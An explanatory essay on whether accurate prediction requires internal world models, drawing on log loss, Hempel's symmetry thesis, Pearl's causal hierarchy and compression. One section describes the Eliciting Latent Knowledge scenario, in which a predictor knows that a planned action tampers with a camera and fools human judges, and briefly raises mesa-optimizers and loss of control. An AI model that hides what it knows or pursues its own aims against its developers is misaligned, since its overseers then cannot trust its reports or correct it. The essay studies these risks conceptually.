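# Does Accurate Prediction Require Internal Models That Matter for AI Alignment?

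## Predictors, world models and the argument that links them to safety

A predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to what comes next, or to what is missing, given the data it has. A weather program that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 per cent is a predictor. So is a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could follow. Systems built on language models now write software and answer hard scientific questions, and researchers disagree about what happens inside them when they do. Some think a system must build a model of a complicated world to predict it well. If they are right, a model of a world full of people with goals and plans may contain goals and plans too. This possibility matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what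 their developers and users intend.

### How a language model learns to predict

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, divide its training into three stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The network assigns probabilities to each next token, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. The second stage, instruction tuning, uses examples of requests paired with good responses. The third, preference training, uses pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better.

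Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards models for succeeding at tasks. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants through reinforcement learning. Post-training is the common name for everything after pretraining.

To generate text with a predictor, a program picks a token at random according to the predictor's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the predictor again on the longer text. During pretraining, the network always receives the real text so far, whatever probabilities it gave, so its outputs don't affect its next input. When the network generates text, its outputs become part of its input, and if the text contains commands that a computer carries out, they also change things in the world.

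### Log loss

The usual measure of a predictor's accuracy is log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A lower loss is better. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and halving the probability given to what happened adds one bit to the loss on that outcome.

| Token that came next | Probability the predictor gave it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
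| on | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| the | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| mat | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The log loss is (2 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 2 bits per token. A predictor that gave "mat" a probability of 1/2 and the other two tokens the same probabilities as before would score 1.33 bits. One that gave "mat" only 1/1024 would have a loss of 10 bits on that token and score 4.33, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the average. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, uses the standard term for the loss on a single token, surprisal, and points out that it is also the minimum number of bits needed to store that token using the predictor.

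AI companies mostly report the same quantity using natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, so 2 bits becomes about 1.39. They also report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A loss of 2 bits gives a perplexity of 4, which means the predictor did as well on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

The lowest achievable log loss depends on the data. No predictor can average less than 1 bit per toss on a fair coin. Log loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. Two predictors with nearly equal log loss may also differ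 a great deal in what they have learned, because log loss is an average over all tokens. If only one token in a thousand depends on understanding who is deceiving whom in a story, a network that saves 3 bits on each such token lowers its overall loss by only 0.003 bits per token.

Still, companies care about this number and are lowering it quickly. OpenAI published the log loss of 13 of its pretrained models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

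### Three grades of world model

A world model is internal structure that represents the process behind the data. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, notes that the term has no agreed definition, and much of the disagreement over whether language models have world models comes from people using the term to mean different things. A game of noughts and crosses can illustrate three grades of world model. Suppose a network learns to predict written records of games that list only the moves (X centre, O top left, X top right, and so on).

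The weakest grade is a state representation, in which the network encodes how things currently are. After those three moves, something inside it represents crosses in the centre and top right, a nought in the top left, and six empty squares. The record doesn't list the position, so the network has to infer it from the moves.

A transition model also encodes how each action would change each state. If O now takes the bottom left, the move fills that square, blocks the diagonal where X has two crosses, and passes the turn to X. If O plays anywhere else, X can take the bottom left and win.

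The strongest grade is a causal model, which also encodes what would happen if something were changed from outside. Suppose a bystander slides the nought from the top left to the bottom left by hand. No rule permits this and no record contains it, but it clearly frees the top left and blocks X's diagonal. A network without a causal model might go on treating the top left as occupied, because the record still shows a nought there. The bystander's move is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside rather than merely observing its value. A nought in the bottom left is evidence about how O plays only if O put it there.

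Mitchell describes a similar scale for models of the solar system, from the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another later. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. These models correspond roughly to the three grades. Andreas ranks the look-up table below all of them, because it is a store of memorised answers and is useless for any question outside it.

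The alternative to a world model is a heuristic, a local rule that gives right answers in familiar cases without representing the process behind them. Mitchell's example is a network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions in photographs. It learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer because the training photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. In noughts and crosses, the rule "never repeat a square the record has already named" keeps every predicted move legal until somebody wins, without tracking which player holds which square. A predictor that also had a few hundred rules about common replies could reach quite a low log loss.

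### The argument in four steps

Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that a network trained to predict the next word learns a world model, one that takes in people and "their hopes, dreams, and motivations". This runs several claims together. Taken apart, and with the further claim that gives them their importance for safety, they are:

1. Accurate prediction over a rich domain requires capturing the process behind the data.
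2. Capturing that process requires a world model and not a heap of heuristics.
3. Where the process includes agents, the model includes their goals and planning.
4. That structure can steer what the system does.

"Capturing" in step 1 means that the system contains, in some form, the information about what generates the data. Step 2 is about what form that information takes. There is some reason to accept each step, but each can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

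Jurafsky and Martin's examples of text prediction illustrate the appeal of step 1. To complete "The square root of 4 is" a model needs some arithmetic, and to complete a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* it needs a fact about literature. But from their last example, "The professor said that he", a model may learn only that professors go with male pronouns. That association lowers the loss on text with the same pattern but contains very little about professors. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) gives an example from astronomy of accurate prediction without knowledge of the underlying process. Kepler's laws accurately predicted the positions of the planets decades before Newton found the law of gravitation, which explains their motion as well as the paths of cannonballs and the tides. A defender of step 1 can reply that planetary positions are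 a narrow domain, and that anyone who also had to predict cannonballs and tides would have needed Newton's law. That reply seems fair, but it makes step 1 depend heavily on what counts as "rich".

Even if a network contains the relevant information, that information may be fragmented. Quanta Magazine reports on a language model that researchers from Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its directions between any two points were nearly perfect, so it had plainly absorbed a lot about which streets lead where. But it had no coherent map of the street network, and its performance collapsed when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets at random. The case for step 2 is that a shared representation is more economical than many separate ones. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, observe that text refers to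 the Golden Gate Bridge in countless phrasings and languages, and that a network predicts better if it connects them all to one internal representation. They also note that the task a network is trained on tells us little about how the network performs it, which weakens confident claims on either side. Researchers therefore have to examine a network's internals to find out whether training has produced a unified representation or a collection of fragments.

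A network could have all three grades of world model for the noughts-and-crosses board and still contain nothing about what the players want. If the players in the records choose their squares at random, there is no goal to capture, and if they follow a memorised drill, a list of their habits is enough to predict them. So step 3 depends on the agents' behaviour being hard to predict except through their goals. This is true of good players in unfamiliar positions, because a predictor needs some way of finding good moves to put high probability on their next move. Even then, "includes their goals and planning" combines two claims, since a network may encode the fact that X is trying to get three in a row without searching for moves that would achieve it.

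As for step 4, a predictor of noughts and crosses that represents the players' goals represents two opposed goals. It uses each player's goal to predict that player's moves, much as a detective reasons about what a burglar wants without wanting it, and this does not push the game towards either result. That changes when someone samples X's moves from the network and plays them against a real opponent, because the structure that represented X's goal now selects X's moves. Writers who call a language model a simulator, meaning a predictor that people use to generate continuations, have this situation in mind. A separate worry is that training might produce a mesa-optimizer, a system that searches for outputs that score well on an objective of its own, which need not be the goal of anyone it models.

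### Why safety researchers care

A system may contain information that it does not report, and this concern depends only on the first half of the argument. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and illustrated it with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. Its predictor takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure tests many sequences on the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to human judges. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their footage would still look excellent. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some way have registered the tampering, but the people watching see only a diamond on a pedestal.

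The obvious remedy is to train a second output, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for cases they can understand. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the predictor has computed gives the same answers as one that predicts what a human viewer would believe, so training on those cases does not distinguish the two. Their answers differ exactly where humans are fooled. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of analysis that the predictor uses an orderly network of variables, and they grant that a real one would be messier and might exploit simple heuristics. Step 2 matters in practice because researchers have some hope of finding and reading the fact of tampering if it is stored in one place inside the system, but may find nothing to read if it is scattered over thousands of local rules.

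The other reasons for concern depend on the later steps of the argument. If a predictor contains a working mechanism for planning, because the people it predicts make plans, then developers who meant to build a forecaster may have built a system that can also work out how to achieve goals. If that mechanism serves an aim, whether copied from someone in the data or acquired in training, the system might pursue that aim against its developers' wishes. The most extreme outcome is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

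Most AI systems that people use today are post-trained models rather than pure predictors, and increasingly they are agents, systems that act in the world with limited human oversight. The term "pure predictor" describes the network as it stands after pretraining, or a component of a larger system, like the predictor in the SmartVault. There is some dispute about how much of the finished product the predictor accounts for. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that gains in capability were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The two views are compatible, but the distinction between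 pretraining and later methods affects how to read the evidence. A goal that researchers find in a deployed agent may have come from rewards in post-training, in which case it would not be evidence about whether prediction alone produces goals. Conversely, even if a pretrained network has no aims of its own, an agent that a company builds from it may have some.

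## Hempel's thesis that prediction and explanation have the same structure

The claim that accurate prediction requires capturing the process behind the data is closely related to an older one in the philosophy of science. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event and predicting it take the same reasoning, carried out at different times. If they were right, anyone who can predict an event by sound scientific means already knows enough to explain it. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (Douglas, 2009) recounts that most philosophers had abandoned the proposal by the late 1960s. Their objections show where the inference from accuracy to understanding goes wrong and how much of it still holds.

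### Explaining by deducing from laws

A chunk of ice floats in a beaker of water with its top above the surface. One might expect the water to rise as the ice melts, but the level stays the same. By Archimedes' principle, the ice weighs as much as the water that its submerged part displaces. Melting doesn't change its weight, so the ice turns into exactly the volume of water that it had been displacing. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), gives this as an example of what he called deductive-nomological explanation, from the Greek word for law. Such an explanation is an argument. Some of its premises describe particular conditions C₁, …, Cₖ (ice is floating in this beaker, the room is warm). Others state general laws L₁, …, Lᵣ (Archimedes' principle, the conservation of mass). The conclusion E describes the event:

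C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ; therefore E.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an adequate explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* lists:

1. E follows deductively from the premises.
2. The premises include general laws, and the deduction fails without them.
3. The premises have empirical content, so that observation could test them.
4. The premises are true.

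Hempel recognised that the requirement of empirical content is redundant, because premises that entail a description of an actual event already have empirical content. The requirement of a law is important, because without it "the ice melted and the level stayed the same" would explain why the level stayed the same, simply by entailing that it did.

The thesis also raises the question of what a law is. Hempel contrasts "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with "all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald". Both might be true without exception, but the gas law supports a conclusion about what would have happened to a cylinder of oxygen if someone had heated it. The generalisation about the board gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member, and it doesn't explain why Harry Smith, who is a member, is bald. Hempel admitted that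 he had no satisfactory definition of a law, and philosophers still haven't agreed on one. The difference may not matter for a predictor that only has to fill in the records of 1964, because a rule about the school board can lower its log loss as much as a law of nature can.

### Two claims in one thesis

For Hempel, an explanation gives grounds to expect the event, so the same argument could have predicted it if someone had known the premises early enough. He illustrates this with artillery. Gunners knew from experience that a cannon shoots furthest when its barrel points up at 45 degrees, and Galileo explained this by deducing it from his laws of motion. In modern notation, and ignoring air resistance, a shot fired over level ground at speed v and angle θ lands at a distance of v² sin(2θ)/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This distance is greatest when θ is 45 degrees. The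 same laws also predict equal ranges for 40 and 50 degrees, and for 30 and 60, which Galileo thought perhaps nobody had ever observed.

The gunners predicted the best firing angle as well as Galileo did, but they had no idea why it was 45 degrees.

In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction differ only in practical respects, such as whether the event is already known to have happened. Philosophers called this the symmetry thesis. In 1965 Hempel divided it into two claims:

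- Explanations predict: every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction.
- Predictions explain: every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation.

He defended the claim that explanations predict, and he left the claim that predictions explain as "an open question".

Only the claim that predictions explain would let us infer understanding from accuracy. If explanations predict, a system with no grounds for expecting an event hasn't explained it, but a system that does expect the event may still not understand it. The two claims are easy to confuse, since anyone who has seen understanding produce accuracy will be inclined to treat accuracy as a sign of understanding. That may often be reasonable, but it is less so the more ways there are to predict accurately without understanding.

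### Explanations that could not have predicted

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued, against Hempel, that some good explanations could never have served as predictions. Only people who have had syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, so a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to earlier syphilis. But only a small percentage of people with syphilis develop paresis, so the right forecast for a patient with syphilis is that paresis won't follow.

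Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not adequately explain paresis, because it so seldom leads to paresis. Otherwise we could explain a man's winning first prize in the Irish sweepstakes by saying that he had bought a ticket. (Adolf Grünbaum also criticised Scriven's example in 1963, and Scriven published a rejoinder.) Hempel also considered skin cancer, which strong ultraviolet radiation often doesn't cause, though we cite the radiation as the explanation when it does. He suggested that we tacitly add the premise that the person was sensitive to radiation. Our only evidence for this premise may be the cancer itself. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing and thought them legitimate, since anyone who asks why the cancer developed already grants that it did. They are also consistent with his thesis, which says only that the premises would have predicted the cancer if we had known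 them beforehand. Doctors with a separate test for sensitivity could have known them.

In *Statistical Explanation*, Wesley Salmon (1971) raised a deeper objection, rejecting the idea that explaining an event means giving grounds to expect it. An atom may have only a tiny chance of decaying in the next hour, and if decay is truly random, no further fact determines whether it will. On Salmon's view, we then understand the atom's decay, if it happens, just as well as we would have understood its staying intact.

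These disputes look less serious for a predictor that outputs probabilities. Scriven treated a forecast as a yes or a no. A predictor given only a patient's syphilis history minimizes its expected log loss by assigning paresis a probability of zero if the patient has never had syphilis and the correct small probability if they have. Learning that a patient had syphilis therefore improves the forecast, even though paresis remains unlikely. The same applies to Salmon's atom, because giving each outcome its true chance achieves the lowest possible expected log loss. So perhaps the most defensible version of Hempel's claim is the weaker one that knowing the explanatory facts improves the probabilities one can give.

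### Predictions that explain nothing

Small whitish spots inside the cheeks, called Koplik spots, are often an early sign of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the illness that follows, and could even deduce it from a supposed law that measles always follows Koplik spots. But nobody would say that a patient has a high fever because he had spots in his mouth, so this looks like a clear case of a prediction that doesn't explain.

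Hempel raised the case himself and did not think it decisive. He suggested that our reluctance may come from doubts about whether the generalisation is a law, since a local inoculation with a little measles virus might produce the spots without the full disease. This reply seems to weaken his thesis more than it defends it. He judges whether the generalisation is a law by asking what would happen if a doctor produced the spots artificially. That is a question about an intervention, and records of ordinary patients don't give us the answer, however well they support predictions about other ordinary patients.

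Israel Scheffler raised a different objection, that scientists can predict without any law. If they have measured many pieces of metal and found every time that electrical resistance rises with temperature, they have good grounds for predicting that the next piece will behave the same way. When it does, nobody would offer the earlier measurements as the explanation. Likewise, a long record of coin tosses is a good basis for predicting the share of heads in the next thousand, but it doesn't explain that share.

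Hempel's answer depends on what justifies such predictions, a question on which theorists of probability disagreed and which he left open. In Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a sample of past cases gives a definite probability to a claim about a new case by logic alone. A prediction made this way needs no law, so on this view Scheffler is right about it. Some statisticians accept the prediction only on the further assumption that the selection of cases is a random process with certain general statistical features. That assumption is a statistical law, and adding it to the premises makes the prediction a potential explanation.

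Language models bear on this argument because they start from enormous numbers of particulars. Pietsch points out in *Nothing New Under the Sun* that their training involves only stretches of text, with no hypotheses about language itself. He argues that the result is nonetheless an aggregate of vast numbers of probabilistic laws, each relating combinations of input tokens to probabilities for the next one. If he is right, a trained model does predict from general rules, but those rules need not explain anything. "After 'the professor said that', expect 'he'" is such a rule, and it is more like the bald school board than the gas law. Pietsch also argues that variety in the training text helps to separate spurious relationships from necessary ones. Variety no doubt removes many coincidences, but only those that some of the text contradicts.

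### The flagpole and the pills

One can defend the claim that predictions explain by restricting it to predictions that use genuine laws. Scriven observed that people can predict a storm from cows lying down in a field, though the cows don't explain the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Hempel by arguing that such a forecast may rest on an accidental generalisation, in which case it isn't the scientific prediction he was writing about. This restriction makes the claim safer but less useful for judging predictors, because we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a predictor relies on laws.

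Sylvain Bromberger found an example in which the law is beyond dispute. A vertical flagpole stands on level ground in sunshine. From its height h, the sun's angle θ above the horizon and the law that light travels in straight lines, we can deduce the length of its shadow, h/tan θ. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and the deduction explains why the shadow is that long. But we can also deduce the height of the pole, s × tan θ, from the shadow's length s, the same angle and the same law. This argument meets all four of Hempel's conditions, but Salmon observes in *The Second Decade (1958-67)* that few people would concede that the shadow explains the height of the pole.

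Hempel had considered a similar case, the pendulum. The time T that a simple pendulum takes for a full swing depends on its length l by the law T = 2π√(l/g), so a pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds. We readily explain the period by the length, but not the length by the period. Hempel doubted that this preference had any clear basis. He considered the defence that we can change the length at will and thereby control the period, and objected that we can also change the period at will, by changing the length.

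His objection works only because he keeps the pendulum in one place. On the Moon, where gravity is weaker, the same pendulum swings more slowly, though its string is the same length. So the period can be changed without changing the length, whereas changing the length in any one place always changes the period. The flagpole is similar. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shining a lamp on the tip of the shadow shortens it without changing the pole.

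Salmon's own best-known counterexample concerns relevance. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so John Jones fails to become pregnant. The argument is valid, its premises may well be true, and the deduction needs the generalisation. But the pills are irrelevant to the result, because the probability that a man becomes pregnant is zero with or without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* quotes Salmon's conclusion that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". They are also harmless for log loss, since a predictor that has learned the rule about men on the pill correctly gives John's pregnancy a probability of zero.

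Both examples seem to fail as explanations because they don't cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse, and the pills don't cause John's failure to become pregnant. Defenders of Hempel found this diagnosis unhelpful because they thought a theory of explanation should clarify causation, which they wanted to analyse in terms of regularities. But the regularity between pole and shadow holds in both directions, so that analysis is at least incomplete.

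Explanations may not always need causes, though. Douglas reports an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. If we could freeze a shower of tossed sticks in mid-air, more of them would lie near the horizontal than near the vertical, because there are more ways for a stick to be horizontal. This is a good explanation, and it cites no cause. Still, the causal diagnosis seems right for the flagpole and the pills, and it suggests a test, which is to ask what would happen if somebody shortened the shadow or took away the pills.

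### The barometer

A falling barometer is a good predictor of a storm but does not cause it, since low atmospheric pressure causes both. Salmon discusses the example as another prediction that fits Hempel's model without explaining anything. Adding numbers to the example also shows what log loss can and cannot detect.

Suppose that pressure is low on one day in three. On those days the barometer's needle falls with probability 0.9 and a storm comes with probability 0.9, independently of each other. On other days neither happens. A weather diary records only the needle and the storms. In the long run the days divide up like this:

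| | Storm | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle falls | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Needle steady | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The 0.27 is 1/3 × 0.9 × 0.9. The probability of a storm is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9 when the needle falls and 0.03/0.70, or about 0.04, when it stays steady.

Two different causal models fit this diary. In the pressure model, low pressure moves the needle and brings the storm, as described. In the needle model, pressure plays no part. The needle falls at random on 30 per cent of days, each fall causes a storm with probability 0.9, and on the remaining days a storm arises with probability 3/70. These probabilities give the same four numbers as in the table. The two models therefore assign the same probability to every possible diary, so extra entries would never help us choose between them. Their log loss is also identical, at about 1.20 bits per day for needle and storm together.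 Both models are useful for forecasting storms, because they reach a loss of 0.32 bits per day with the barometer, compared with 0.88 at best without it.

Then someone opens the case and forces the needle down. In the pressure model, this doesn't affect the weather, so the probability of a storm that day stays at its usual 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3. In the needle model, the probability of a storm is 0.9.

Recording the pressure as well would not settle the question. The longer diary would show that on low-pressure days a storm comes with probability 0.9 whether or not the needle fell, which seems to show that the needle doesn't cause storms. But the diary also fits a third model, in which a falling needle lowers the pressure and low pressure brings the storm. Suppose the needle falls with probability 0.3, a fall always produces low pressure, pressure is low with probability 1/21 when the needle is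 steady, and low pressure brings a storm with probability 0.9. This model again gives every entry in the longer diary the right probability, and in it forcing the needle down again gives a 0.9 chance of a storm.

More generally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, a common cause of two effects and a chain through the same middle variable imply the same statistical relationships under the standard assumptions. In this case, we reject the chain because we know how barometers work, which we didn't learn from the diary's statistics.

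### Seeing and doing

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a general result about what data can settle, and the barometer is one example of it. The paper uses structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. A structural causal model lists the variables in a system, gives each one a function that computes its value from other variables and outside influences, and puts a probability distribution on the outside influences. In the pressure model, the needle's function takes in the pressure and a random factor that makes the instrument stick one time in ten. An intervention replaces one function with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Forcing the needle down replaces the needle's function but doesn't change the storm's function, which doesn't take the needle's position as an input.

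Every such model answers questions at three levels, which Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining:

| Level | A question about the barometer |
|---|---|
| Seeing | The needle has fallen. How likely is a storm? |
| Doing | If someone forces the needle down, how likely is a storm? |
| Imagining | The needle fell and a storm came. Would the storm have come if someone had held the needle still? |

In symbols, the answer to the question about seeing is P(storm | fall), which is 0.9 in both the pressure model and the needle model. The answer to the question about doing is P(storm | do(fall)), where "do" marks an intervention, and this is 0.3 in the pressure model and 0.9 in the needle model. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that data from one level almost always leave questions at the higher levels undetermined. "Almost always" here means that exceptions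 exist but make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible models. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up the idea as "no causes in, no causes out". More data of the same kind won't settle the higher-level questions, and neither will more computing power.

Someone who already knows something about the causes can get around this problem. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that their subject requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. With suitable assumptions, observational data can reveal a lot about the effects of interventions. A person who knows that pressure drives both the needle and the weather, and that the needle has no influence on the weather, can work out from the original diary that the probability of a storm after forcing the needle is the overall frequency of storms, 0.3.

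Unlike a weather diary, text contains reports of experiments, repairs, accidents and sabotage, along with many statements that tampering with a barometer does not change the weather. A language model that learns to predict those sentences has learned something about interventions, even if only how people describe them. The theorem therefore leaves open whether language models contain causal models. It does mean that low log loss on passive observations is not enough to establish that a predictor contains one, since a predictor with the wrong causal model, or none, can do equally well.

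### From arguments to mechanisms

Even if the critics were wrong and every adequate prediction were a potential explanation, it wouldn't follow that an accurate AI system has captured the process behind its data. Hempel's thesis is about arguments, which consist of sentences that a person can write down and check, but a neural network can give probabilities without producing any argument for them.

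In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon distinguishes two conceptions of explanation. On the epistemic conception, which he attributes to Hempel's main account, an explanation is an argument that gives grounds for expecting an event. On the ontic conception, which Salmon came to prefer, an explanation shows how the event fits into the patterns and mechanisms that exist in the world. Neither conception is about mechanisms inside the predictor. To get from Hempel's thesis to a claim about neural networks, we need an extra premise, roughly that if a system predicts accurately, then parts of it correspond to the laws and conditions from which someone could deduce its predictions.

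Hempel himself gave a reason to doubt this premise. Replying to another of Scriven's objections, he noted that an experienced carpenter or gardener may judge the area of a circle very accurately without being able to define it, and that a garage mechanic may be remarkably good at finding what is wrong with a car without being able to cite any general laws. His point was that the laws hold even if the person cannot state them. But it follows that skill at judging outcomes is poor evidence about whether a person has the laws in mind, and there is no obvious reason to treat a network differently. However, Hempel did not require explanations to be presented as formal arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a diagram or a simulation can satisfy his conditions implicitly. A network might therefore contain the equivalent of an explanation without containing any sentences.

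The philosophical objections show that a predictor can be accurate without a causal model, but a network trained to predict might still acquire one. Whether it does is a question for experiments. For example, researchers have looked for Newton's mechanics in transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on planetary orbits. Agents that must keep acting well when their environment changes may need a causal model, since an agent that tried to stop storms by holding a barometer's needle still would soon do badly.

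### What understanding would add

Even a good world model may fall short of understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) treat a world model as roughly a transition model, one that tracks the states of objects and the rules by which they change. They deny that human-level understanding consists in having such a model, though they do not deny that AI systems could understand things.

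One of their examples is Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a computer made of dominoes. Each domino pops back up shortly after it falls, so chains of dominoes can carry signals repeatedly. Someone lays 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first, and the network tests whether 641 has any divisors other than 1 and itself. If it finds one, a signal runs down a track that Hofstadter calls the divisor stretch. For 641, a certain domino on that track never falls. A model that tracks every domino can explain this by the fact that none of its neighbours ever fell, because none of their neighbours did, and so on back to the start. This explanation is true, but it leaves out the reason the domino stays standing, which is that 641 is prime.

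Gupta and Pruthi make similar arguments about mathematical proofs and physics. Someone can check that each step of a proof follows from the last without seeing why the steps come in that order. Someone can also picture electrons jumping between orbits, as in Niels Bohr's model of the atom, without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at specific frequencies.

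A defender of world models can answer that "641 is prime" could be one of the states the model represents. Gupta and Pruthi reply that this makes the idea impossible to refute, since its defenders can patch any failure by adding richer states, and that it amounts to putting the understanding in by hand. This is a fair criticism of loose talk about world models, but it is less convincing about a particular network, because researchers can test whether the network has such a state. They can look for an internal variable that separates primes from other numbers, alter it, and see whether the prediction for the last domino changes. Such a variable would also be useful to a predictor, because working out whether a number is prime takes far less computation than simulating thousands of dominoes.

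Douglas agrees that the symmetry thesis failed, and she blames its requirement that an explanation be able to predict the event it explains. She connects explanation with prediction in another way. In her view an explanation is a tool for thinking, and it belongs in science because it leads to new predictions, which then test it. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers could use the same laws to infer that another planet was pulling on it, and so find Neptune. A forecaster who attributes rain to low pressure will look for rain wherever pressure is low, discover that temperature and moisture matter too, and improve the explanation. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots leads to no such predictions. Scriven offered evolutionary theory as a science that explains without predicting, but Douglas holds that it does yield predictions, such as that nobody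 will find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

If Douglas is right, success on more of the same data is weak evidence that a predictor has anything like an explanation, and success in unfamiliar conditions is better evidence. For example, a model that predicts the weather from a barometer's needle can be accurate until someone moves the needle. Success in new conditions still can't settle the question, because a very large set of local rules may happen to cover conditions that look new to the testers.

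Douglas also asks why anyone needs explanations. Salmon had imagined a being like Laplace's demon, which knows every fact and can predict everything, and wondered what use it would have for the question "why?". Douglas answers that our minds, unlike the demon's, are finite, and explanations organise a world that would otherwise be too complicated for us to manage. A neural network can hold far more facts than a person can, but its capacity is also finite. If explanations are useful to people because our capacity is limited, something similar may be useful to a predictor that has to fit a great deal of data into a limited number of weights.

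## Compression as evidence of understanding

A language model's weights take up far less space than its training text. To predict that text well, the model has to exploit regularities in it, and some researchers regard this as the beginning of understanding. They usually describe it as compression, which means storing data in fewer bits. Pachocki treats training a compressor and training a predictor as equivalent. That equivalence is exact, but what good compression shows about understanding is much less certain.

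### How a predictor compresses text

Compression is lossless if a program can recover the original exactly. Arithmetic coding is a lossless method that works with any predictor. In the earlier example, a predictor gave the tokens "on", "the" and "mat" probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, in a fixed order, giving each a share proportional to its probability. It keeps the share of "on", the token that actually came first, and divides that share among the possible second tokens in the same way.

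| Token | Probability | Its share of the current interval | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 1/4 | from 1/2 to 3/4 of the way along | 32/64 to 48/64 |
| the | 1/2 | from the start to 1/2 | 32/64 to 40/64 |
| mat | 1/8 | from 3/8 to 4/8 | 35/64 to 36/64 |

(The third column depends on the order of the tokens, which is arbitrary.) In binary, 35/64 is 0.100011, and every number that begins with those six digits lies in the final interval, so the compressed file is 100011.

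A decoder can reverse this if it has the same predictor and a way to determine when to stop. The number 35/64 lies in the share of "on", so the first token is "on". The decoder then runs the predictor on "on", divides the interval as the coder did, and finds that the number lies in the share of "the", so the second token is "the".

The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities, 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/64 = 2⁻⁶, so it takes 6 bits to pick out. The total log loss on the three tokens is also 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 bits, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. When the intervals line up less neatly, the file is slightly longer than the total log loss, but Greene notes that the difference is only a couple of bits even for a long text. A predictor with a log loss of 2 bits per token can therefore compress a 100,000-token novel to about 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes.

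A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If it stores a text in L bits, it has in effect given that text a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, used this fact to generate text with gzip, a common compression program that replaces strings repeated from the last 32 kilobytes with short references to the earlier copy. He loaded it with Shakespeare and searched for the continuations that it compressed best. The result had speakers' names and line breaks in plausible places, but the speeches were mostly nonsense.

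Gzip can compress Shakespeare, but nobody thinks it understands him, so compression alone is not evidence of understanding. The argument has to depend on how much a system compresses. Exploiting exact repetition saves a limited number of bits, so a compressor that does much better must be exploiting something else, such as grammar, facts or the plot. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how low the loss has to be before we should say that a system understands.

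### Short descriptions

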